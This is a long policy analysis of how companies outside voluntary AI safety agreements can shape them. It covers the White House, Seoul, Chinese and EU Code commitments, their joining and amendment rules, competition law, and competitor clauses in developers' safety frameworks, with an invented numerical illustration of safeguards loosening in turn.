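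The rule that matters most for non-signatories is that only coalition members could propose a minimum. Any one member could lower it for everyone. This is close to Manzini and Mariotti's toughest firm principle, except that the toughest player had to join first. It also fits Gruber's view that opponents can soften an agreement's terms after joining it.

The outsiders kept contributing. Under the strict terms, each member of a coalition of k players had to give 5k, so a coalition of average size accounts for about half of the group's total, and each outsider for at most about 9 points. That is above the 5 that would have suited them best, but below the 12.3 that people gave without a coalition. Selection probably explains some of the gap, since the more generous players may have been the ones who joined.

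The published version, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), concludes that voluntary coalitions work less well than compulsory participation because of the trade-off between participation and commitment. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares three rules by which members can vote on the terms: unanimity, qualified majority and simple majority. Changing the rule altered how much coalitions demanded but made no significant difference to overall welfare.

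### Rules about how many must join

A convener could also announce that an agreement will take effect only if everyone signs, so that nobody can benefit from staying out. Anke Gerber and her co-authors compared a rule requiring full participation with one that allowed partial participation and one that tried for full participation first and fell back on partial. The full-participation rule was the most effective. Requiring everyone to sign risks ending with no agreement, but the weaker requirements did not lead to more agreements.

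McEvoy (2008) found a similar result when members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement themselves. Significant numbers of members broke their promises, and the group as a whole provided less. When a coalition could form only if all players joined, the group provided significantly more.

These results favour all-or-nothing agreements, but such a rule also gives the toughest firm a veto while the terms are still being negotiated. A convener would do better to settle the terms before announcing the rule. Even then, it would have to convince a large developer that it would abandon the agreement if that developer refused to sign.

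*The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems*, a survey of this research, reports that people tend to cooperate more under rules they have chosen than under rules imposed on them. But a significant share of players never manage to set up an institution, and they often do badly. The survey therefore does not conclude that letting people choose is better than enforcing rules from outside.

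All these experiments leave out much of what companies care about. The Magdeburg students earned about 11 euros each and the Amsterdam players about 24. No participant had customers, lawyers or a regulator to worry about, and joining brought no good publicity. The experiments are better evidence about how people react to free-riding than about how much a particular company would demand to sign.

### Whether members behave differently from outsiders

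The value of a company's signature to a convener depends on what the company does after signing. Two statistical studies of environmental programmes give reasons to doubt that value.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme run by the American chemical industry's trade association, and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) studied Climate Challenge, under which American electricity companies made voluntary promises to the government about greenhouse gases. Companies that joined early did more to cut their emissions than those that joined late, whose cooperation was largely symbolic.

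Companies chose whether to join each programme, so the differences may reflect what kind of company joins as much as what joining does. The finding about late joiners is still relevant, because a company that holds out and then signs is a late joiner. If its signature is likely to be symbolic, the convener should be reluctant to loosen the terms to get it.

### What researchers have measured for AI

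In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to break its models' safeguards. A company got the point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

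The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the trained parameters a thief would want, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because most of them did not require it to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applies to them.

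Earlier signatories tended to score higher, as in the electricity programme. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. All six had signed in the first round, and they made up the entire membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But they are also some of the largest companies on the list, with more staff to do the work and write about it, so signing early may have had little to do with their scores.

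The bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues scored only signatories and had no scores from before the companies signed. A company that scored 60% might have done the same without promising anything. The researchers recommend that future agreements require companies to report what they did, partly to clarify whether the promise changed their behavior.

The July 2023 commitments covered models more powerful than any the industry had released. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have released several new models without the commitments applying to any of them. The change therefore made the terms stricter for the newcomers, which would be surprising if they had bargained for easier ones. The wording alone does not show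 who proposed the change.

A German benchmark allows a direct comparison between signatories of the EU Code and other developers. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Germany's federal printing company, Bundesdruckerei, evaluated 39 language models from 13 developers for use in the German public sector. The evaluation included a score for how well each developer documents its models, based on 21 questions worth up to two points each. Twenty of the questions came from the documentation form in the Code's Transparency chapter.

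Eighteen of the models came from the signatories Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These models averaged 27.6 points out of 42, against 26.3 for the other 21. Dalerci and colleagues call the difference marginal. It is arguably even smaller, because one question is whether the developer has signed the Code, and a yes earns two points. Without that question, signatories average about 25.6 and non-signatories still average 26.3.

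| Area of documentation | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The signatories scored higher than the non-signatories on how their models may be used and lower in the other four areas. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that this reflects the companies' businesses more than the Code. The signatories mostly sell access to their models and need usage policies for their customers, while more of the non-signatories publish their models' weights, which means documenting the architecture and how to get access. Two models from Meta, which refused to sign, scored 31, the same as the best models from Google and OpenAI. Apertus 70B, from Swiss AI, had the highest score, 38. Swiss AI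 also did not sign, but it designed the model with the AI Act in mind.

A gap this small could also depend on who did the scoring. Two team members scored the models independently and used an AI system as a check. Its scores differed from theirs on 27.4% of the answers, which a team member then reviewed. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which appears to describe the same set of questions, says that one researcher did most of the manual scoring and a second scored only a subset.

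The benchmark also does not measure the effect of signing. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, came out before the Code existed, so their developers could not have written the original documentation to comply with it. The AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike, so their scores could be close even if every firm complies fully.

### What a signature is worth

If signing an agreement changes a company's conduct very little, the company loses little by refusing, and the convener should concede little for its signature. A convener that weakens a clause to win over a refuser weakens it for every signatory, and the new signatory may still carry on as before. But a company with little to lose by refusing can hold out for longer, which helps it if the convener mainly wants signatures.

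The AI scores are consistent with this but don't establish it. To measure the effect of signing itself, a study would have to compare the same companies before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that did not sign.

Even a reliable finding that signing changes nothing would have two possible explanations. The signatories may have promised only what they were already doing, or reluctant companies may have had the demanding parts removed before anyone signed. In the second case, the reluctant companies' influence would explain the lack of any difference between signatories and outsiders.

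## What the agreements say about joining and changing the text

A reluctant company that wants a clause removed has to persuade someone who can remove it. Unlike the EU Code, the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 give nobody this power, because they have no procedure for latecomers to join or for anyone to amend the text. Even so, companies joined both sets of commitments after their launch, and the wording of the White House commitments changed when they did.

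### Two versions of the White House commitments

In July 2023 the seven original companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). It consists of a preamble, a clause on scope and eight commitments, with no rule for adding a company or revising the wording. In the preamble, the companies state that they intend their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and that any of them may promise more than the text requires. A signatory had no formal way to ask for less.

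The commitments had no procedure for joining, so the White House, as convener, chose the new members. The Biden administration announced eight more companies in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) described the September promises as "mirroring" those of July 2023. The two texts are nearly the same, but the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) differs from the July version in at least two places.

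One change was to the scope clause, whose benchmark was the industry's best released model in July and the signing company's own best model in September. The new wording left a small gap for a company that doesn't release its best model. Suppose the most capable released model rates 7 on some scale, and a company with an unreleased model rated 9 releases another rated 8. The July wording covers the release, because the new model is rated higher than any released model. The September wording arguably doesn't, because it refers to the most advanced model the company has "produced", whether or not the public can use it. Nothing suggests that anyone asked for this gap.

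The other difference is a new sentence in the preamble, which recognizes that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles" and that how a company manages risk under each commitment depends on what each system can do. The July preamble, which appears in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, has no such sentence. The addition suits several of the companies that joined in September, such as Salesforce and Palantir, which are better known for building software around models than for training the largest ones. It gives them grounds for treating a commitment such as guarding model weights as mainly other companies' responsibility.

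This change favours newcomers, but it only partly meets the test of influence. None of the eight companies is known to have asked for it publicly. Amazon and Microsoft, which had already signed, also sell access to other developers' models and may have wanted the same sentence. Officials could also have added it on their own once they were dealing with a more varied group. Even if the newcomers did bring it about, they were about to sign, so we can learn little from their case about what a firm that refuses to sign could achieve.

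It is also unclear whether the seven original companies adopted the September wording. Wang and colleagues say the White House modified the scope of the commitments, but the government published two separate documents. If each document applies only to the companies that agreed to it, a convener can offer different terms to companies that join later without changing the earlier agreement. That would help a company that wants an exception for itself more than one that wants to change the rules for the whole industry.

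### Four more names in Seoul

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents, names sixteen companies and lists eight numbered commitments. Again, there is no rule for adding a company or changing the wording. The closest thing to an amendment procedure is a provision that the companies' approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

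In practice, each company sets out its approach in its own safety framework, which it can revise without anyone's permission. A company that finds the Seoul terms too strict therefore has little need to get them amended. It still has to set thresholds and explain how it chose them, but nobody has to approve them.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has gained signatories, but its wording has stayed the same. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that Nvidia, the start-up Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had joined. The document's update log lists that addition as the only change since publication.

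The four companies joined the week before a summit in Paris, the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The text made no exception for companies that joined late, but many signatories missed the deadline. In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen and two, Nvidia and Magic, from the later four. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists MiniMax and 01.AI from the later four, and Mistral AI and Zhipu AI from the original sixteen, among the companies without a framework.

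Four companies are too few to show whether latecomers take the commitments less seriously. But MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list without having published a framework and stayed on it without publishing one later, and a company that can join on those conditions has no reason to bargain for easier wording.

### Terms that depend on outsiders

Some wording in these agreements refers to things that signatories don't control. The Seoul commitments, for example, apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The most advanced model need not belong to a signatory, so if a non-signatory releases a much better one, a signatory's next model may not match it. On a literal reading, the commitments would then not apply to the signatory's model.

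The July 2023 White House wording had the same weakness, but the September wording removed it. No company is known to have claimed an exemption on these grounds, and a developer that did would have to argue that its own new product was weak. The gap is more useful to a company that stays somewhat behind the leaders and never claims to have caught up.

The Seoul signatories also promise to "take into account emerging best practice, international standards, and science" on AI risk. A non-signatory can therefore change what the signatories have to consider by helping to write an international standard or publishing a testing method that others copy. It doesn't need the convener's permission or an invitation to sign. This influence is weak, though, because a signatory can consider a standard and decide not to follow it.

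Governments provide another indirect route. Signatories are supposed to set their risk thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". A well-connected non-signatory could press officials to recommend higher or lower thresholds to its competitors. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the text does not require a company to publish the advice it receives.

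### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

In December 2024 China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat belongs to a research institute under the industry ministry, published AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul text. The commitments are the closest thing in AI to a rival code, but there is no evidence that the companies meant them as a reply to Seoul.

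Much of the Chinese text overlaps with the Seoul commitments. The companies promise to set up teams that manage safety risks throughout a model's life and to test their models, including by red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They also promise to be more open about their models' limits and to support safety research. The Seoul commitments have a counterpart to each of these promises. The Chinese text puts more emphasis on protecting data and the underlying hardware and software, while Seoul's security provisions focus on model weights.

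The Chinese commitments have no equivalent of Seoul's thresholds for intolerable risk, and no promise to withhold a model from release if it exceeds one.

The Chinese commitments do not appear to have influenced the Seoul text. The British government's one recorded update came about two months after the alliance published the Chinese commitments, and it only added names. Two of the four new companies were Chinese, which would have been a natural reason to bring the texts closer together, but both joined under the existing wording. If either text influenced the other, the Seoul text probably influenced the Chinese commitments, since it came first. But both also drew on practices developers already used, such as red-teaming.

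A rival code can matter even if the original doesn't change, because it makes it easier for the companies that sign it to stay out of the original. DeepSeek, for example, can point to its public promises about testing and openness when asked why it has not signed the Seoul commitments. This makes its absence less embarrassing, so the conveners have less leverage if they want it to accept thresholds.

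### The EU Code's written rules

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited outsiders to take part in drafting the EU Code. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) was open to model providers, companies that build on their models, industry organizations, civil society groups, rightsholders, academics and other independent experts. Companies that took part did not have to sign the Code.

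According to the European Commission, any company that provides a general-purpose model, or expects to, may sign the finished Code. The company emails a form signed by someone with the authority to bind it, and there is no deadline. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission also offered to answer questions from companies that were still deciding. Those companies could therefore contact the convener directly, but the text was already final.

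A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, so it can threaten to leave if it objects to how the AI Office interprets a measure. If it left, it would lose the Code's lighter supervision. A company that has already refused to sign can't make this threat.

The amendment procedure is less complete. The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. It may organize a formal update in response to new technology, changing risks or experience with the AI Act, and it may propose a faster process. It then shares the new text with the signatories "for their consideration" and invites them to sign it. The Commission's explanation leaves open who may propose an amendment, whether non-signatories will see a draft, and what happens to a signatory that prefers the old version.

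Under these rules, the AI Office controls when a revision starts, and each signatory chooses whether to accept the result. Signatories do not vote on the text, but every update requires new signatures, so any of them can refuse to sign. If several large developers made it known that they would not sign a stricter version, the AI Office would have to decide how much their signatures mattered. An outsider that wants a clause changed might do best to find signatories that share its objection.

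Non-signatories have good reason to track such a revision. They must tell the AI Office how they comply with the AI Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and access to their models. If a revision makes the Code stricter, they may have more gaps to explain.

The AI Office also gave signatories some flexibility at first in how it applied the Code. The Commission accepted that they might need time to put all the measures in place, and undertook to treat those that had not finished as acting in good faith. This gave companies a reason to sign the existing text without waiting for changes.

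### Who sits on the Signatory Taskforce

The Code's practical meaning depends largely on guidance, which signatories can discuss with the regulator in their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined the Taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. The European Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum.

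Under these rules, as Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) summarizes them, the members are Code signatories that choose to join, and the AI Office chairs the meetings. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) reports that most signatories had joined at the launch. A company that refused to sign, such as Meta, has no seat. The position of a partial signatory is less clear. The membership rule, as both summaries describe it, does not distinguish between companies that signed the whole Code and those that signed part of it, so on a plain reading xAI, which signed only one chapter, could join. However, the Commission lists xAI apart from the other signatories, and the AI Office could try to limit a partial signatory to discussions of the chapter it accepted.

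That limit would matter, because the meetings cover more than one chapter. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a session on 17 July 2026 that covered both copyright and marginal-risk clauses in safety frameworks. The AI Office discussed a measure requiring signatories to help rights holders learn about the web crawlers that collect training data. It also explained what else it expects companies to disclose about respecting copyright. If xAI is allowed to attend such a discussion, it can help interpret copyright provisions it declined to sign.

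The Taskforce can discuss how to apply the Code's commitments, comment on draft guidance, exchange views on new technology, and collect research and expert opinion. Its role is advisory, so it can't amend the Code, and the AI Office decides what goes into the guidance. Commenting on drafts is probably the most valuable of these powers, since guidance that interprets a measure leniently can weaken it without changing the Code's text.

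Companies that have not signed can still respond to the AI Office's formal public consultations, which the Taskforce's comments do not replace. The Taskforce may gather views from third parties, but outsiders have no right to an invitation. A company can also apply to join the European Commission's AI Advisory Forum, which advises on applying the AI Act. Its 174 members come from industry, civil society and academia, and the Commission chose them from more than 700 applicants.

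Members' main advantage over outsiders is probably timing, because they may already have commented on a draft by the time a public consultation opens. The public record does not show whether the AI Office has changed a draft in response to members' comments. The rules require only one meeting a year, but members can request more, and the Taskforce met four times in its first six months. All four meetings were before August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models were due to begin. The AI Office publishes high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality, so outsiders learn roughly what the members discussed, but only afterwards.

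### What competition law allows

Competitors that meet to write standards take a legal risk, and a company they leave out could try to use it against them. EU law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. A safety standard could do this if it required tests that only the largest developers can afford, and if customers then refused to buy from anyone else. But standards can also bring benefits, so the Commission's guidelines on horizontal cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors, describe when a standard will normally be lawful. Under the 2023 version, the following conditions must hold:

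- all competitors in the affected market can take part in choosing the standard;
- the procedure is transparent enough for outsiders to follow the work at each stage;
- no company has to comply with the standard;
- anyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal. A regulator or court would have to examine its likely effects on the market. The guidelines also allow for cases where a small group has to develop the standard, particularly if it keeps other companies informed and consults them.

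The Taskforce would be hard to challenge under these rules, because any provider can sign the Code and then ask to join, and the members advise a public authority that makes the decisions itself. A firm that refuses to sign would have trouble showing that anyone had shut it out, since it could sign, take part and withdraw later, though it could complain that it has to accept the Code before it can discuss what the Code means. Private meetings at which a few developers settle standards among themselves, which the White House Accord appears to provide for, are easier to challenge.

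American law also gives open standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards body's work against any harm to competition before finding the work unlawful. A body that has notified the antitrust authorities faces ordinary damages instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body must have procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A closed group of leading AI developers would have trouble meeting these conditions. The Act protects the standards body but not the companies taking part.

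Companies can also break the law by manipulating an open process. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, had recruited people to join the association that wrote a private electrical code and vote against approving plastic conduit. Many state and local governments adopted the code as law, but the US Supreme Court held that this alone did not make the companies immune from antitrust liability. The same reasoning could apply to an AI standard if legislators began to adopt it.

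The same body of law strongly protects companies that petition the government directly. A non-signatory that lobbies officials for looser terms therefore faces less legal risk than a group of signatories that agree on those terms privately.

A developer left out of private meetings could argue that its competitors were writing rules that customers and officials would soon treat as compulsory. It could add that it had no chance to comment and that the rules raised its costs without making anyone safer. No AI developer appears to have publicly made this argument about any of these agreements. The lawsuits that Crowell & Moring mention instead allege coordination to slow AI development.

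One reason may be that companies are often comfortable outside a voluntary agreement, where they have no obligations under it. A company that sued would also have to show that the agreement harmed competition. Even then, a court could award damages or order the group to stop, but it would not rewrite the safety terms to suit the claimant. The argument is more useful as a warning during drafting, when a convener worried about lawsuits might invite comments on the text from companies it had not planned to consult.

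### Who can join, propose and decide

The table gives the written rule where one is known, and otherwise what has happened in practice.

| Agreement | Who can join | Who can propose a change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No written rule; the White House announced new groups | No written rule | The White House issued the changed wording in September 2023 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No written rule; four companies joined in 2025 | No written rule | No one named for the common text; each signatory for its own framework |
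| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Seventeen companies signed through the industry alliance | Not known | Not known |
| EU Code: text | Any current or future provider of a general-purpose model | The AI Office can start an update; no stated right for others | The AI Office runs the update; each signatory decides whether to sign it |
| EU Code: guidance | Signatories can join the Taskforce | Taskforce members can comment on drafts; anyone can respond to public consultations | The AI Office |
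| US testing agreements | A developer that reaches an agreement with CAISI | Either party | Both parties |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies have signed | Signatories, on standards, at their meetings | Signatories, on standards |

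## Safety rules that loosen when competitors do less

Several Seoul signatories have safety policies that let them do less if their competitors do less. A developer outside the agreement can therefore lead a signatory to relax its safety measures just by releasing a model, without any change to the agreement's text.

Competitor clauses rest on an argument about marginal risk. If people can already get dangerous help from a rival's poorly protected model, a second model with similar abilities adds less danger than it would alone, so strict safeguards on it prevent less harm. This argument is reasonable when one company applies it once and is right about how dangerous the rival's model is. It works less well when the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges the rival, or when several companies apply it one after another.

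### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

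OpenAI added the competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also tell the public about the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it.

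OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Presumably the same people would decide whether a competitor had triggered the clause. They would struggle to assess a rival's closed model, which outsiders can usually test only with its safeguards on. They could also underestimate those safeguards, because a company may monitor its users closely without publishing how.

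OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak, because OpenAI could keep it with very few safeguards if the rival had almost none. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but harder for anyone outside the company to check.

However, OpenAI's framework defines the High level for biological and chemical weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. A model that gives a novice meaningful help beyond those tools counts as High, even if many other companies have since released models that do the same. A competitor could therefore affect which safeguards OpenAI requires for such a model, but not whether it needs safeguards.

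### Other developers' versions

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presents its safeguards partly as recommendations for the whole industry. The company reasoned that some of them do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and wrote that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause, which lets OpenAI relax its rules only after a dangerous model is released. Google DeepMind could cite a lack of similar measures elsewhere as a reason not to adopt a safeguard in the first place, and outsiders would not see a rule change.

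The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a clause that could apply earlier than OpenAI's. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and to press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause includes no promise to seek regulation. If Anthropic had kept its promise, a developer that triggered the clause might have loosened Anthropic's safeguards but also brought stricter rules on all developers, including itself.

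Under the definition of risk in Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, competitors' models could affect how Meta classified its own. A model reached the most serious level if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. If a competitor's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own no longer did so uniquely. Meta's model would then fall into a lower category, and the company would not need an exception.

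| Policy | Trigger | What may loosen | Disclosure | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards | Public acknowledgement | More protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | Adoption of the framework's measures | None specified for this case | None specified for this case |
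| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Required safeguards | Acknowledgement of the overall risk | None specified, though the added risk had to be small |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools or models already enable the same harm | The model's risk category | None specified for this case | None specified for this case |

In all four policies, the company itself judges whether the condition holds. None of the policies distinguishes between signatories and non-signatories, so a fellow signatory that releases a poorly protected model can trigger a clause as easily as a company that refused to sign.

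The clauses also give more influence to outsiders close to the frontier. If a small company with a weak model drops every safeguard, OpenAI still has no reason to adjust its own rules, because that model isn't dangerous enough. This fits the prediction from bargaining models that an outsider matters more when its absence harms the signatories more.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would have to consult governments before loosening its restrictions.

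The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy made the clause much easier to trigger. Any frontier developer, not just a rogue state, could trigger it if its lack of safeguards seriously endangered the world, even if catastrophe was not imminent. The pledge to pause remained, but a competitor's conduct could now lower the standard Anthropic had to meet to avoid a pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

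Anthropic gave several reasons. The science of testing models had not kept up, so it often could not say clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others of the danger. Governments had done less than it had hoped, in a political climate hostile to regulation. One company could hardly put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone, especially those against model theft by a well-resourced state. Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

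The last reason generalizes the competitor clause. To use the 2024 version, Anthropic had to identify a rival that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, a close race is enough to remove the duty to pause, even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

The change is the clearest case of a developer loosening a written commitment and citing competition, but it is weaker evidence about the influence of non-signatories. Anthropic did not attribute the change to any particular non-signatory, and its closest competitors included OpenAI and Google, which had signed most of the same agreements. Two of Anthropic's other reasons, the state of testing and the lack of regulation, would have applied even if every developer had signed every agreement. Competition may also have been partly an excuse.

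One can read the new policy more favourably. A company that can't keep a promise may do better to replace it openly than to redefine "safe enough" until any model passes. And if Anthropic kept a promise to pause that no competitor shares, that might remove a relatively careful developer from the frontier without slowing anyone else. Whether this is right depends on how much Anthropic influences other developers by staying at the frontier, which is hard to measure.

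### An illustration with three companies

Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack in a given year is 1%. Two signatories, A and B, each have a policy that lets them release a model if it raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. Real policies don't set a figure like this, but it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

1. A company outside the agreement releases a model that is very good at planning cyberattacks, with weak safeguards. The chance of a serious attack rises from 1% to 5%.
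2. Company A has a similar model ready. Before the outsider's release, A could have added at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it had planned strict safeguards. It now tests the outsider's model, confirms the danger and invokes its competitor clause. A tenth of 5% is 0.5 points, so A drops some of its safeguards and announces that it has done so. The chance of an attack rises to 5.5%.
3. Company B compares its own model with everything now available, including A's. A tenth of 5.5% is 0.55 points. B relaxes its safeguards too, and the chance rises to 6.05%.

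The outsider caused most of the increase. But A and B together added 1.05 points, about five times the 0.2 points they would have added if each had kept to the original limit. Neither broke its own policy. B could correctly say that it had added no larger a share than A, because A had raised the baseline for B.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if the company counted earlier relaxations by others as well as its own. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival might not help. Suppose the strength of safeguards is rated from 0 to 10, with the outsider at 2 and A at 8. A relaxes to 5, still well above the outsider. B compares itself with the outsider and relaxes to 3. A could then relax to 2.5 and keep its promise, because it would remain above the outsider. The outsider's level is the lower limit for both companies, so if it drops to 1, they can relax further.

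A fixed baseline would stop most of this. If A and B measured their added risk against the original 1%, each could add only 0.1 points, whatever the outsider did. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, to decide whether a model is dangerous, but its competitor clause then lets it adjust the safeguards.

It also matters whether the outsider can undo its release. If it published the model's weights, people will keep copies, so the higher risk is more or less permanent. If it sold access through its own servers, it could strengthen its safeguards a month later, and A would lose its stated reason for relaxing its own. A should then restore its safeguards, but A and B could each cite the other's weakly protected model as a reason to wait. A clause requiring a company to review its decision after a set period would make this delay harder to sustain.

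The example leaves out reasons A might not relax its safeguards. Its customers may want them, its staff may object to loosening them, and an attack that used its model could cost it far more than the safeguards did. A may also find strict safeguards worth keeping if attackers prefer its model to the outsider's, since the marginal risk is then higher than a comparison of test scores would suggest.

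### What the EU AI Office told signatories

In Europe, a signatory that wanted to use a competitor clause would have to justify it to the AI Office. The Signatory Taskforce discussed these clauses at its meeting on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office wanted companies to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

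The German trade publication Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office published its account of the meeting on 3 August, and it describes the office's position in stronger terms. It says companies would have to meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and that pointing to a competitor would not be enough. According to the article, a company would have to document which competing model it used for comparison and which checks it still carried out, and the AI Office could reject the evidence. But the article mixes the AI Office's position with its own interpretation, and CADE mentions neither requirement in its two summaries. The limit to exceptional circumstances is therefore well supported, but the details of what a company would have to prove are less certain.

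Even on the stricter account, the AI Office has not said how to tell whether a competitor's model is less safe. Digital Magazin reports that the office raised the question at the meeting but offered no final method. Until it does, a signatory can't be sure what evidence would be enough, which probably discourages companies from trying to relax their safeguards. But a signatory that has already relaxed them could argue that it broke no clear rule.

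The position had some force because the AI Office could use its enforcement powers from 2 August, about two weeks after the meeting. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the office sent to developers on 24 August. A company that invoked its clause after that date would have to expect questions from a regulator that could act on the answers.

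The position also reduces an outsider's influence, at least in Europe, if the AI Office lets firms cite a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to loosen their own only in exceptional cases. The AI Office can also address those weak safeguards directly if the outsider offers its models in Europe. It can do much less about a developer that stays out of the European market, although attackers in Europe might still download its model.

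OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how a legal duty can limit a company's own clause about competitors. The document publicly summarizes the safety framework that the company maintains under the EU Code, and it also serves as the framework required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. If a model's remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it unless further measures reduce the risk enough, and this rule has no exception based on what competitors do.

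The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers any incident that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard under the *Preparedness Framework* because of a competitor, it would still have to show under the *Frontier Governance Framework* that the model's risk was acceptable, including the risk of much smaller disasters.

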